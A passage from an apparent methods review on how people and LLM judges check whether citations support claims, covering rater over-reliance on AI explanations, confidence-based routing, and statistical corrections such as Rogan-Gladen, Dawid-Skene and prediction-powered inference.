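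Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured how often that kind of shortcut goes wrong. Human reviewers checked 250 scientific claims, each paired with a related but supposedly insufficient passage. They found that 10.8% of the pairs were not valid examples, because the passage supported or refuted the claim, or the case was ambiguous or faulty. Across this and a second, smaller audit, two annotators agreed on validity 94.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74.

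Deleting part of the evidence doesn't always make it insufficient. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* removed sentences or phrases and asked people whether enough evidence remained. Sometimes enough did, because the deleted part was irrelevant or its information appeared elsewhere.

Experts agree much less when they judge whether an argument has enough evidence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether comments in peer reviews of papers gave sufficient evidence. They agreed on 84% of 353 comments by human reviewers, but kappa was only 0.06. If two experts gave the rarer answer equally often, these figures imply that when one gave it, the other did so only about one time in seven.

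Related work on "sufficient context" is about whether retrieved text is enough to answer a question. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Joren and colleagues found that large models tend to answer even when the text is insufficient, while small models abstain or make mistakes even when it is sufficient. A correct answer is therefore not evidence that the cited text was enough, because a large model may have learned the answer in training.

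### Audits of citations in AI research tools

Few recent studies have people check the citations of AI search systems claim by claim. Many instead validate an automatic score by asking experts which of two reports they prefer. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) show why that is a poor test of citations in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They compared experts' preferences among reports from tools such as OpenAI Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit with an LLM judge's citation scores. The experts and the LLM judge favoured the same report only about 42% of the time, counting ties as a possible outcome.

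Hwang and colleagues then asked people about the citations directly. On the same claims, people and the LLM judge agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported the claim, and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation gave at least partial support. The LLM judge was usually more lenient than the people, as GPT-4o was in the TREC study. Hwang and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed on the same claims, so we can't tell whether 69% is low for this task.

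*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) had two annotators each judge 100 cited claims, 50 from each of two systems. The first annotator found 78% of claims fully supported for both systems, while the second found 78% for one system and 86% for the other. Whether the systems appear to differ therefore depends on the annotator, and with 50 claims per system, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

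The annotators also found a fault in the automatic scorer, which had marked 14 claims as unsupported when both people found support. In all 14 cases, the scorer had read only part of the cited passage, and in 13, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the cutoff. Raters in any audit that gives them excerpts could miss supporting evidence in the same way.

### Where raters go wrong

People who know a subject can fill gaps in the evidence from memory. In the TREC study, a human judge chose "full support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy. The cited passage mentioned Kennedy but didn't establish the rest. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes relied on what they already knew. Asking judges to copy out the words that establish each part of a claim would expose such gaps.

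Judges also missed support that was in the cited passage. A judge chose "no support" for the claim that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gave both ages. Thakur and colleagues found that judges overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of passages, even though most passages were only 500 to 1,000 characters long.

Accepting a passage because it is on the right topic is a different mistake, and instructions can address it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, told annotators to ask whether the cited authority supports the proposition, not whether it is merely relevant. Training examples also matter. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to recognize insufficient evidence using only passages on unrelated topics. When tested on related passages that people had confirmed were insufficient, the model labelled 57% as support. People may also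 learn to judge support by topic if their practice examples are too easy.

Sufficiency is also harder to judge when a claim has several citations. TREC systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but judges saw only the first, so a sentence that needed two passages could be rated at most partially supported. Judging the passages together fixes this but makes it easier to accept a claim they don't fully support. If one article reports the Aldry overspend and another reports rising steel prices, both parts of the claim have a source, but there is still no evidence that steel prices caused the overspend. Raters also have to check that the sources are about the same thing, since two articles about "the bridge repairs" may cover different bridges or different years.

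Finally, a rater may treat "not found" as "false". The best evidence for this comes from a language model. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one expert-chosen abstract for each of 406 biology claims. Its verdicts matched the expert labels only 60.3% of the time, and 52.2% when it had five abstracts from a search instead. In both cases it labeled too many claims as refuted because it treated a lack of support as evidence against them. A person who searches a long document and finds no support for a claim could easily do the same.

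### Is insufficiency harder to judge than contradiction?

There is good reason to think that insufficient evidence is harder to judge than contradictory evidence. A rater can establish a contradiction by pointing to one statement that rules the claim out. To establish insufficiency, they have to notice the part of the claim that lacks support, then read the whole passage to confirm that nothing in it supplies that part. The passage with the overspend and the price rise has no false or conflicting word to alert them.

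Apparent contradictions can also mislead raters, as the Christian Bale example shows. A conflicting word is easy to spot, but the rater still has to judge whether the claim and the evidence could both be true.

The available agreement figures don't show whether insufficient evidence is harder for raters to detect than contradiction. *SimInter* reports its highest agreement, an AC1 of 0.99, for contradiction, but raters used that label for only 1.3% of claims. Two people who each gave it to a random 1.3% of claims would reach an AC1 of 0.97. A direct test would pair each claim with three versions of its passage: one that establishes the claim, one that omits the decisive fact, and one that replaces that fact with a conflicting one. If raters wrongly accept the second version as support more often than the third, insufficiency is harder to detect.

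### A procedure for checking a citation

1. Read the claim before the passage. If you can't tell what it means, label it "unclear" and stop. Otherwise, list its parts, including any cause or comparison. The claim about the Aldry repairs has three: the overspend, the rise in steel prices, and the link between them.
2. Open the whole cited passage, with enough of the surrounding text to see whom and what it describes. If you can't open it, record "source unavailable", which is different from "no support".
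3. For each part of the claim, copy the words that establish it. You may use ordinary language and simple arithmetic. If you need any other fact, write it down and treat that part as unsupported, unless the study's rules allow the fact.
4. Compare the strength of the claim with the words you copied. Check whether it turns an association into a cause, a possibility into a certainty, a particular group into everyone, a past state into a present one, or a range into an exact figure.
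5. Read the claim aloud after "According to this passage". Would the passage's author accept it exactly as worded?
6. If something conflicts with the claim, ask whether both could still be true. Choose "contradiction" only if they could not.
7. Otherwise, choose "full support" if every part passed steps 3 to 5, "partial support" if only some did, and "no support" if none did. Only full support counts as sufficient.
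8. If the claim has several citations, judge each one alone and then all of them together. For the joint verdict, write out how the passages combine, and check that they refer to the same people, places and dates.
9. If the study also needs to know whether the claim is true, search for outside evidence afterwards and record that verdict separately. Don't change the sufficiency label because of what you find.
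10. Have a second rater repeat steps 1 to 8 without seeing your label or a model's. An adjudicator can then compare the copied words, which will often show whether one rater missed a sentence or the two applied different rules.

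## Giving raters help from an AI

Help from an AI usually makes raters more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Whether it improves their accuracy overall depends on which cases they judge and whether they see the AI's conclusion or only the evidence behind it.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues had an LLM judge and crowd workers check the same 1,918 sentences for factuality. The judge, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied out relevant quotes and explained whether they supported each claim. It rated a sentence accurate only if every claim was. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for a single worker and 80.6% for the workers' majority vote, though the appendix gives 84.7% for the latter.

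The researchers then looked for sentences on which people did better than the judge. They ran the judge 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the majority verdict. They measured the judge's confidence as the share of remaining answers that gave this verdict. If it was above 62%, they kept the judge's verdict, and otherwise they used the workers' majority. For example, if 33 usable answers split 20 to 13 (61%), they used the workers' majority.

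| Judge's confidence | Sentences | Judge right | Workers' majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | not used |
| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

Using the workers' verdicts on the 280 doubtful sentences added a net total of about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. In a later round, workers also saw the search results and quotes that the judge had found. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

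This kind of routing works only if the AI judge is much less accurate when its confidence is low and people are more accurate than it is on those cases. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

### Critiques, explanations and evidence

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to help raters by critiquing summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who did not, mostly by adopting the model's suggestions. They also found 50% more of the flaws that people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries.

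These results show that suggestions help people find more flaws, but many of those flaws may not have been factual errors. One critique, for instance, was that a summary didn't mention that the story takes place in a video game. Counting the flaws found also doesn't measure how many good summaries raters wrongly rejected. In the story study by Subbiah and colleagues, GPT-4's suggestions led raters to catch more errors but also to raise more false alarms.

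An explanation that ends in a verdict carries a different risk, but it can make raters more accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were false, and other people had written all of them to fool fact-checkers. Workers without help were right 59% of the time. Those who read a ChatGPT explanation were right 74% of the time and took about one minute per claim. Those who read ten Wikipedia passages did about as well, at 73%, but took two and a half minutes.

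The averages hide a large difference between the claims that ChatGPT's explanation got right and those it got wrong.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

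When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, workers who read it did worse than workers with no help, a problem researchers call over-reliance. Showing workers explanations both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but made workers less accurate on the claims that ChatGPT had got right.

By these figures, workers are more accurate overall with explanations than with passages if the model is right on more than about 70% of claims. In the experiment, though, ChatGPT's own verdicts were right on 78% of claims, compared with 74% for the workers who read its explanations. A better model would widen this gap if workers followed it to the same extent. With a model that was right on 95% of claims, they would be right on only 84%. People add accuracy only by catching the model's mistakes, and showing them its verdict makes that less likely.

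### Why evidence alone worked better

Jain and colleagues separated the effect of the judge's evidence from that of its conclusions by showing nine groups of workers different parts of its output and giving a tenth group no help. The table gives the accuracy of individual workers on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row.

| What workers saw | All sentences | Judge right | Judge wrong |
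|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Workers still relied too much on the AI judge when they saw its confidence along with its full output, even though that confidence was low for all these sentences and the instructions warned that the help could mislead them. Workers who saw only the verdict and the confidence also relied on the judge too much. For those who saw the verdict alone, the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant.

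A likely explanation is that a verdict gives raters a reason to stop reading, while quotes leave them to draw the conclusion. Suppose an AI wrongly accepts the claim that buses will return to the Aldry bridge in June, and explains that the article connects the buses with June. A hurried rater may well accept that. But if the rater sees the sentence "In June the council will announce a date for their return", they can see that June is when the date will be announced, not when the buses will return. So quotes can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

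Both studies found that full explanations mislead people, so the evidence for that is strong. The benefit of showing quotes is less certain, because Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. With that many comparisons, chance alone could produce at least one p-value as low as the one for quotes (0.023) nearly one time in five. A group that saw arguments for both verdicts did no better than the unaided group, perhaps because the text was so long that workers ignored it.

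Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, but this didn't reduce over-reliance on the full explanation. Workers spent longer on each sentence with any form of help than without it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested a task closer to checking a summary. Participants judged whether short AI-written answers about three science articles matched the articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the full article, three paragraphs retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation. Those who saw explanations worked quickly but accepted more wrong answers. Those who saw retrieved paragraphs also saved time and were about as accurate as those who saw the full article. The full article may have been the better choice for complex answers, such as a study's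 main finding.

That experiment was a harsh test of explanations because the prompt asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A model asked for a neutral assessment might mislead people less.

### The benefit faded with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated their experiment with workers from the same pool, who by then had more practice. A single worker without help was right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the doubtful ones, up from 67.3%. Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing workers the AI judge's whole output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%.

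With these practised workers, routing gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without help, 90.5% with search results and quotes, and 88.9% with the whole output. Practice may therefore explain about half of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from workers in the first round, while the workers behind the 91.3% could have taken part before, and practised workers reached 90.3% without any help.

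Some of the improvement may also have come from weaker workers being less likely to return, which would raise average accuracy even if nobody learned anything. Either way, help that works for one group of raters may not work for another.

### What the reference labels leave open

In the DeepMind study, three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one rater thought did not need checking. They reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but they don't report an error rate.

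A few wrong labels could matter because the first gain from routing was only about 30 sentences. Careful people may also disagree about the sentences on which the judge was unsure. Crowd workers might match the labels there partly because they share the labelers' assumptions. An independent review of the 280 doubtful sentences, with written evidence for each label, would show how much of the workers' advantage is real.

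Jain and colleagues also don't report what share of the sentences was inaccurate. If it was 12%, someone who accepted every sentence without reading it would score 88%, slightly more than the judge. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the judge or the workers caught more errors, or whether help reduced missed errors or false alarms.

Answers of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong. This penalized workers for admitting doubt but didn't affect the judge, which never gave that answer. The sentences also date from late 2023 and early 2024, so they are a poor guide to how well people can find errors in current models' output.

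### Smaller gains in 2026

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also led two later studies that tried routing on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with crowd workers on facts, reasoning, long texts and deception. On 952 test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority answer 49.9%. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four items over the model alone, too small to distinguish from chance.

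Routing could not help much, since people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The model's confidence was also a poor way to identify those items. On the deception tasks, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement but could not achieve it either. On 12.7% of their 3,957 items, the majority of three unaided workers was right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong. Always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would raise accuracy from Claude's 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, using confidence to choose between the human and model answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

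Both studies chose their routing rules on one set of items and tested them on another, which is a stricter test than the DeepMind study used. Their tasks were also more varied. Routing by confidence may still work for checking summaries, but researchers should first confirm on their own material that people are more accurate than the AI judge when its confidence is low.

These studies mainly gave workers candidate answers with short explanations. Xu and colleagues showed workers the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but the 5.3-point rise where it was wrong was not statistically significant. Shi and colleagues showed up to three candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence, hoping to discourage workers from deferring to it. Even so, on questions that Sonnet had got wrong, the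 workers' majority answer was correct 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it.

On a set of factual questions, help from the assistant made the workers' majority answer 26.3 points less accurate. The assistant could not search the web, but unaided workers may have looked up the answers. Shi and colleagues also collected the aided and unaided answers in separate studies without random assignment, so some of the difference may come from who took part. Neither of these two studies tested giving raters evidence without conclusions. Irons and colleagues came closest to repeating that part of the DeepMind experiment, by using retrieved paragraphs.

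### Should LLM judges replace raters?

The case for replacing raters with an AI is strong. In the DeepMind study, the AI judge was more accurate than the workers' majority, even after the workers had gained practice and scored 85.8%. That judge was built on a 2024 model, and current models are far more capable.

Researchers validate AI judges against human labels, so a judge can score well by sharing the raters' mistakes. The same is true of crowd workers, whose accuracy is measured against the same labels. This common objection to AI judges is therefore a reason to improve the labels, through planted errors and careful adjudication, rather than to keep less accurate raters.

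A better reason to keep people involved is that they make different mistakes from models. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's errors correlated with models' errors at about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Unaided workers corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of eight datasets, even though the workers were less accurate overall. An LLM judge may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the summary, and a second LLM judge may miss them too.

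LLM judges should therefore do most of the routine checking wherever they are more accurate than people when measured against carefully made labels. People are more useful for making those labels and for checking a random sample of the LLM judge's verdicts, including the confident ones. They should do both without seeing those verdicts, or their labels will no longer be an independent test.

### Choices for a study that uses AI help

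Raters should record a verdict before they see any help from the AI, as some evidence suggests that this protects their judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point in the participant's confidence on a five-point scale. However, confident people can be wrong, and all of these participants gave a first answer, so the comparison doesn't show that doing so made them more accurate.

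The practical reason for collecting first verdicts is stronger. Researchers can use them to measure agreement between raters before the AI has influenced anyone, and to see whether each later change corrected a mistake or introduced one. First verdicts would have been useful at TREC, where judges who could see GPT-4o's labels agreed with it more often, but nobody could tell whether they had become more accurate.

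After giving a first verdict, raters should see the source sentences closest to each statement in the summary, with the full document open beside them. They need the full document because a search always returns something, even for a statement that has no support in the source. If the study uses the AI's verdict at all, raters should see it only after they have considered the evidence, and they should have to quote the source to justify changing their own verdict.

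Finally, researchers should randomly assign some raters to work without AI help throughout the study, and give them the same summaries and amount of practice as the others. In the DeepMind study, unaided accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose by almost seven points between rounds. Anyone who compared a later group with help to an earlier group without it could easily have credited the AI with that improvement.

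A comparison of raters with and without the AI's help should include errors that the AI misses, because raters can get worse at catching those even as their overall accuracy rises. A study needs about 170 independent verdicts on such errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 60% to 45%. If raters with help catch fewer of these errors, their verdicts should not serve as reference labels for testing the AI, even if those verdicts are more accurate overall.

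## Correcting a measured error rate for rater mistakes

Researchers who know how often their raters miss errors and raise false alarms can estimate the true error rate from the rate the raters report. The method comes from medical screening, where tests also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Recent work mostly applies it to LLM judges, but the algebra is the same for human raters.

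### From the flagged rate to the true rate

The flagged rate, as before, is sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

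Suppose a rater flags 8% of summaries and has a sensitivity of 0.58, like the freelancers who checked story summaries. If specificity is 0.95, the true rate is 0.03 / 0.53 = 5.7%. If specificity is 0.99, the true rate is 0.07 / 0.57 = 12.3%. Raising specificity by four points therefore more than doubles the estimate. Changing sensitivity by ten points has a much smaller effect. With specificity at 0.95, the estimate is 7.0% if sensitivity is 0.48 and 4.8% if it is 0.68.

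Specificity has this much influence because it applies to the error-free summaries, which are nearly all of them when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, a one-point fall in specificity adds about ten false alarms, while a one-point rise in sensitivity adds only 0.2 correct flags on average. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem when estimating the share of views that go to forbidden content. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Pinterest applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, a flagged rate of 8% needs correcting unless specificity is above 99.2%.

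The flagged rate equals the true error rate only when missed errors and false alarms are equal in number. For a rater with sensitivity 0.58 and specificity 0.95, this happens at a true rate of 10.6%. The rater overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found a case where the mistakes cancelled out. A language model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was exactly the right share, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. With the same miss and false-alarm rates, it would have labelled 28% of tweets as hateful in a set where only 10% were.

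### What an approval is worth

Someone who relies on a single summary wants to know how likely it is to contain an error after a rater has accepted it. Accepted summaries are either flawed ones that the rater missed or good ones that the rater passed, so

chance of an error after acceptance = (1 − sensitivity) × base rate / [(1 − sensitivity) × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)]

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the medical version, the chance that someone with a negative test is healthy. For a rater with sensitivity 0.58 and specificity 0.95, the results are:

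| Base rate | Chance of an error if accepted | Chance of an error if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% | 19% |
| 10% | 5% | 56% |
| 50% | 31% | 92% |

At a base rate of 10%, the chance that an accepted summary contains an error is 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.855), or 4.7%. The rater is equally careful in every row, but an accepted summary is six times as likely to contain an error at a base rate of 50% as at 10%.

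The chance that an approved summary contains an error therefore depends on the source dataset. At FRANK's error rates of 43% for CNN/DailyMail and 92% for XSum, a summary that this rater accepted would still have a 25% chance of containing an error if it came from CNN/DailyMail and an 84% chance if it came from XSum.

### How a ranking can reverse

Sensitivity can also differ between models, since some models' errors are more obvious than others'. Suppose model A makes errors in 20% of its summaries and raters flag 90% of those summaries, while model B makes errors in 30% and raters flag half of those. With no false alarms, A's flagged rate is 18% and B's is 15%, so B looks more accurate even though it makes errors in more summaries.

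Dividing each model's measured error rate by the raters' sensitivity to that model's errors gives 18 / 0.9 = 20% for A and 15 / 0.5 = 30% for B, which restores the right order. Using a single sensitivity for both models leaves the order wrong and widens the gap from three points to more than four. If the two models wrote equally many summaries, raters caught 66% of the errors overall, and dividing by 0.66 gives 27% for A and 23% for B.

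Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make a comparison between them less accurate. Two LLM judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a multiple-choice test with a known key. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. With separate error rates, neither judge's results put Gemma significantly behind, but one judge's interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

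Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, along with the difference between models. This reveals the problem in the biology case, where one judge scored 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen, but it can miss smaller problems. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models were almost tied and the judges' scores did not differ significantly between them, yet applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind Qwen.

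### When raters find no errors

If raters check 100 summaries and find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. A model with an error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of producing 100 error-free summaries in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰), so perfect raters can rule out rates above roughly 3% with 95% confidence. If raters catch only 58% of errors, that 3% limit applies only to the errors they catch, and the limit on the true rate is 3% / 0.58, or about 5%. The 58% estimate comes from 60 flawed summaries and could plausibly be as low as 46%, which would raise the limit to 6.5%.

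A clean result is not evidence of a low error rate if the check's sensitivity is close to zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which would suggest a failure rate below about 4%. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate checked only for crashes, missing replies and breaches of a few fixed rules. An LLM judge commented on many of the problems, but the gate did not use its comments.

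The Rogan-Gladen formula can't give a usable estimate when a rater flags no summaries. With sensitivity 0.58 and specificity 0.95, it gives a true error rate of −9.4%, which is impossible. This result suggests that the specificity figure no longer applies, because a rater with a specificity of 0.95 would review 100 good summaries without a false alarm only 0.6% of the time. Either an adjudicator has removed the false alarms, which raises specificity to nearly 1, or the rater is no longer working as they did when someone measured their specificity.

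### Auditing what raters accepted

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, a careful panel has to recheck some of the summaries, including ones the raters accepted. Rechecking only the flagged summaries shows how many were false alarms but not how many errors the raters missed.

Suppose a rater flags 80 of 1,000 summaries and accepts 920. The panel rechecks all 80 flags and confirms 33. It also rechecks a random quarter of the accepted summaries, 230 in all, and finds errors in six. Each of those six represents four accepted summaries, so the rater probably missed errors in about 24 of the accepted summaries.

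| | Rater flagged | Rater accepted (estimated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary contains an error | 33 | 24 | 57 |
| Summary is error-free | 47 | 896 | 943 |

With the weights applied, sensitivity is 33 / 57, or 58%, specificity is 896 / 943, or 95%, and the true rate is 5.7%. It is easy to forget the weights and calculate sensitivity from the audited summaries alone, where the rater caught 33 of 39 errors, or 85%. Statisticians call the resulting error in the estimate verification bias, and it arises whenever the chance of a recheck depends on the first verdict.

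The corrected rate is imprecise because it depends on only six errors found in accepted summaries. The 95% interval for the share of accepted summaries with an error runs from about 1.2% to 5.6%, or 11 to 51 missed errors. The true error rate could therefore be from 4.4% to 8.4%, and sensitivity from 39% to 75%. Rechecking flags would not narrow these ranges, since the panel has already reviewed every flagged summary.

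A panel can also group the summaries by some sign of risk, such as length or an LLM judge's confidence, and sample at random within each group. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated this with GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The method worked without requiring that confidence to be accurate. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 points with checks allocated in proportion to group size and 4.6 points with the same number for every group.

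### How the uncertainty carries over

Often researchers measure sensitivity and specificity on one set of summaries and use them to correct the rate on another. The corrected rate then inherits the uncertainty of all three numbers. Its variance is approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where F is the flagged rate among n summaries, T the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity measured on m₁ flawed summaries and Sp the specificity measured on m₀ good ones. The denominator makes everything worse as the rater gets closer to guessing.

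Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through an example in which a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

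If a rater flags 8% of 1,000 summaries, with a sensitivity of 0.58 measured on 60 flawed summaries and a specificity of 0.95 measured on 200 good ones, the corrected error rate is 5.7%, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Measuring specificity on 1,000 good summaries would cut the standard error to 2.1 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest a small pilot to find out whether sensitivity or specificity needs more labels. In this example, the best split would be about seven good summaries for every flawed one, although nobody knows which are which before checking them.

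Resampling is an alternative to the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used an LLM to find similar comments in different reviews of the same papers, then corrected the result for the LLM's mistakes using a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. To get a 95% interval, the study resampled whole papers and redrew both rates 10,000 times, then took the middle 95% of the corrected results.

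The correction can produce impossible rates, sometimes because there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity from three labels for one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores for LLM judges were above 100%. Small samples can't explain 28 of these, because their whole confidence intervals were above 100%. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible value means the flagged rate could not have arisen from the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Many researchers round such values to 0% or 100%, which hides this mismatch.

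The same arithmetic applies to a pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit by converting that limit into the share of summaries the rater would flag. With sensitivity 0.58 and specificity 0.95, a limit of 5% becomes a flagged rate of 7.65%. The test then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which lowers the pass mark to about 4.8% with the sample sizes above. Because this rater flags 5% of good summaries, even a model that made no errors would fail more often than it passed.

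### Inferring the truth from several raters

Dawid-Skene models, named after the two statisticians who published the method in 1979, estimate raters' accuracy without an answer key. In these models, each summary has a hidden true label, and each rater has their own sensitivity and specificity. The algorithm starts with a guess at the labels, often the majority vote. It estimates each rater's accuracy from those labels, uses the accuracies to update the probability that each summary contains an error, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

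Suppose three raters each have sensitivity 0.58 and specificity 0.95, and 10% of summaries contain an error. If two of them flag a summary, the probability of an error is

0.10 × 0.58² × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.58² × 0.42 + 0.90 × 0.05² × 0.95) = 87%

The probability that a summary contains an error is 20% if one rater flags it and 1% if none do. A majority vote would treat a summary with one flag as good, but the model counts it as a fifth of an error when calculating the error rate.

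Three raters are the minimum for yes-or-no labels. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, and the shares of those patterns give seven independent numbers, matching the model's seven unknowns: the base rate and two accuracies per rater. Two raters give only three numbers for five unknowns, so many different answers fit equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had labels from only two LLMs, so its result must depend heavily on the starting values, which it set using 400 human labels, and on its other assumptions.

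The multiplication in the formula is valid only if raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose 20% of summaries contain an error, half of the errors are obvious to everyone, and nobody notices the other half. All three raters then flag the same 10% of summaries. Fitting the model to their labels gives an estimated error rate of 10% and perfect rater accuracy. No other calculation can fix this, because perfect raters and a true rate of 10% would have produced the same labels.

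LLM judges share some of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. Even when all ten agree, they are worth only about 3.5 independent judges, or 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). Choosing judges from different model families or changing the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found even less independence, and the best single judge beat the panel. Established methods for combining the votes did not make up the difference.

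Some models relax the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. GLAD, for example, gives each item a difficulty, so it can represent errors that most raters miss. But *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that GLAD assumes raters are as likely to miss an error as to flag a good summary wrongly. That assumption is a poor fit for raters who miss 42% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of good summaries. *JABER* (2026) describes a system that, as verdicts arrive, keeps open two explanations for why raters agree, that they are right or that they share a bias. Telling these apart still requires information from outside the group.

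### Combining a few careful labels with many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of careful labels to estimate how far off the less careful labels are on average. Suppose an LLM judge flags 12% of 10,000 summaries. Experts check a random 300 of them and find errors in 9%, while the judge flagged 13% of those 300. The judge's rate is four points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 12 − 4 = 8%. This method doesn't require estimating sensitivity or specificity, or dividing by a small number.

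A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

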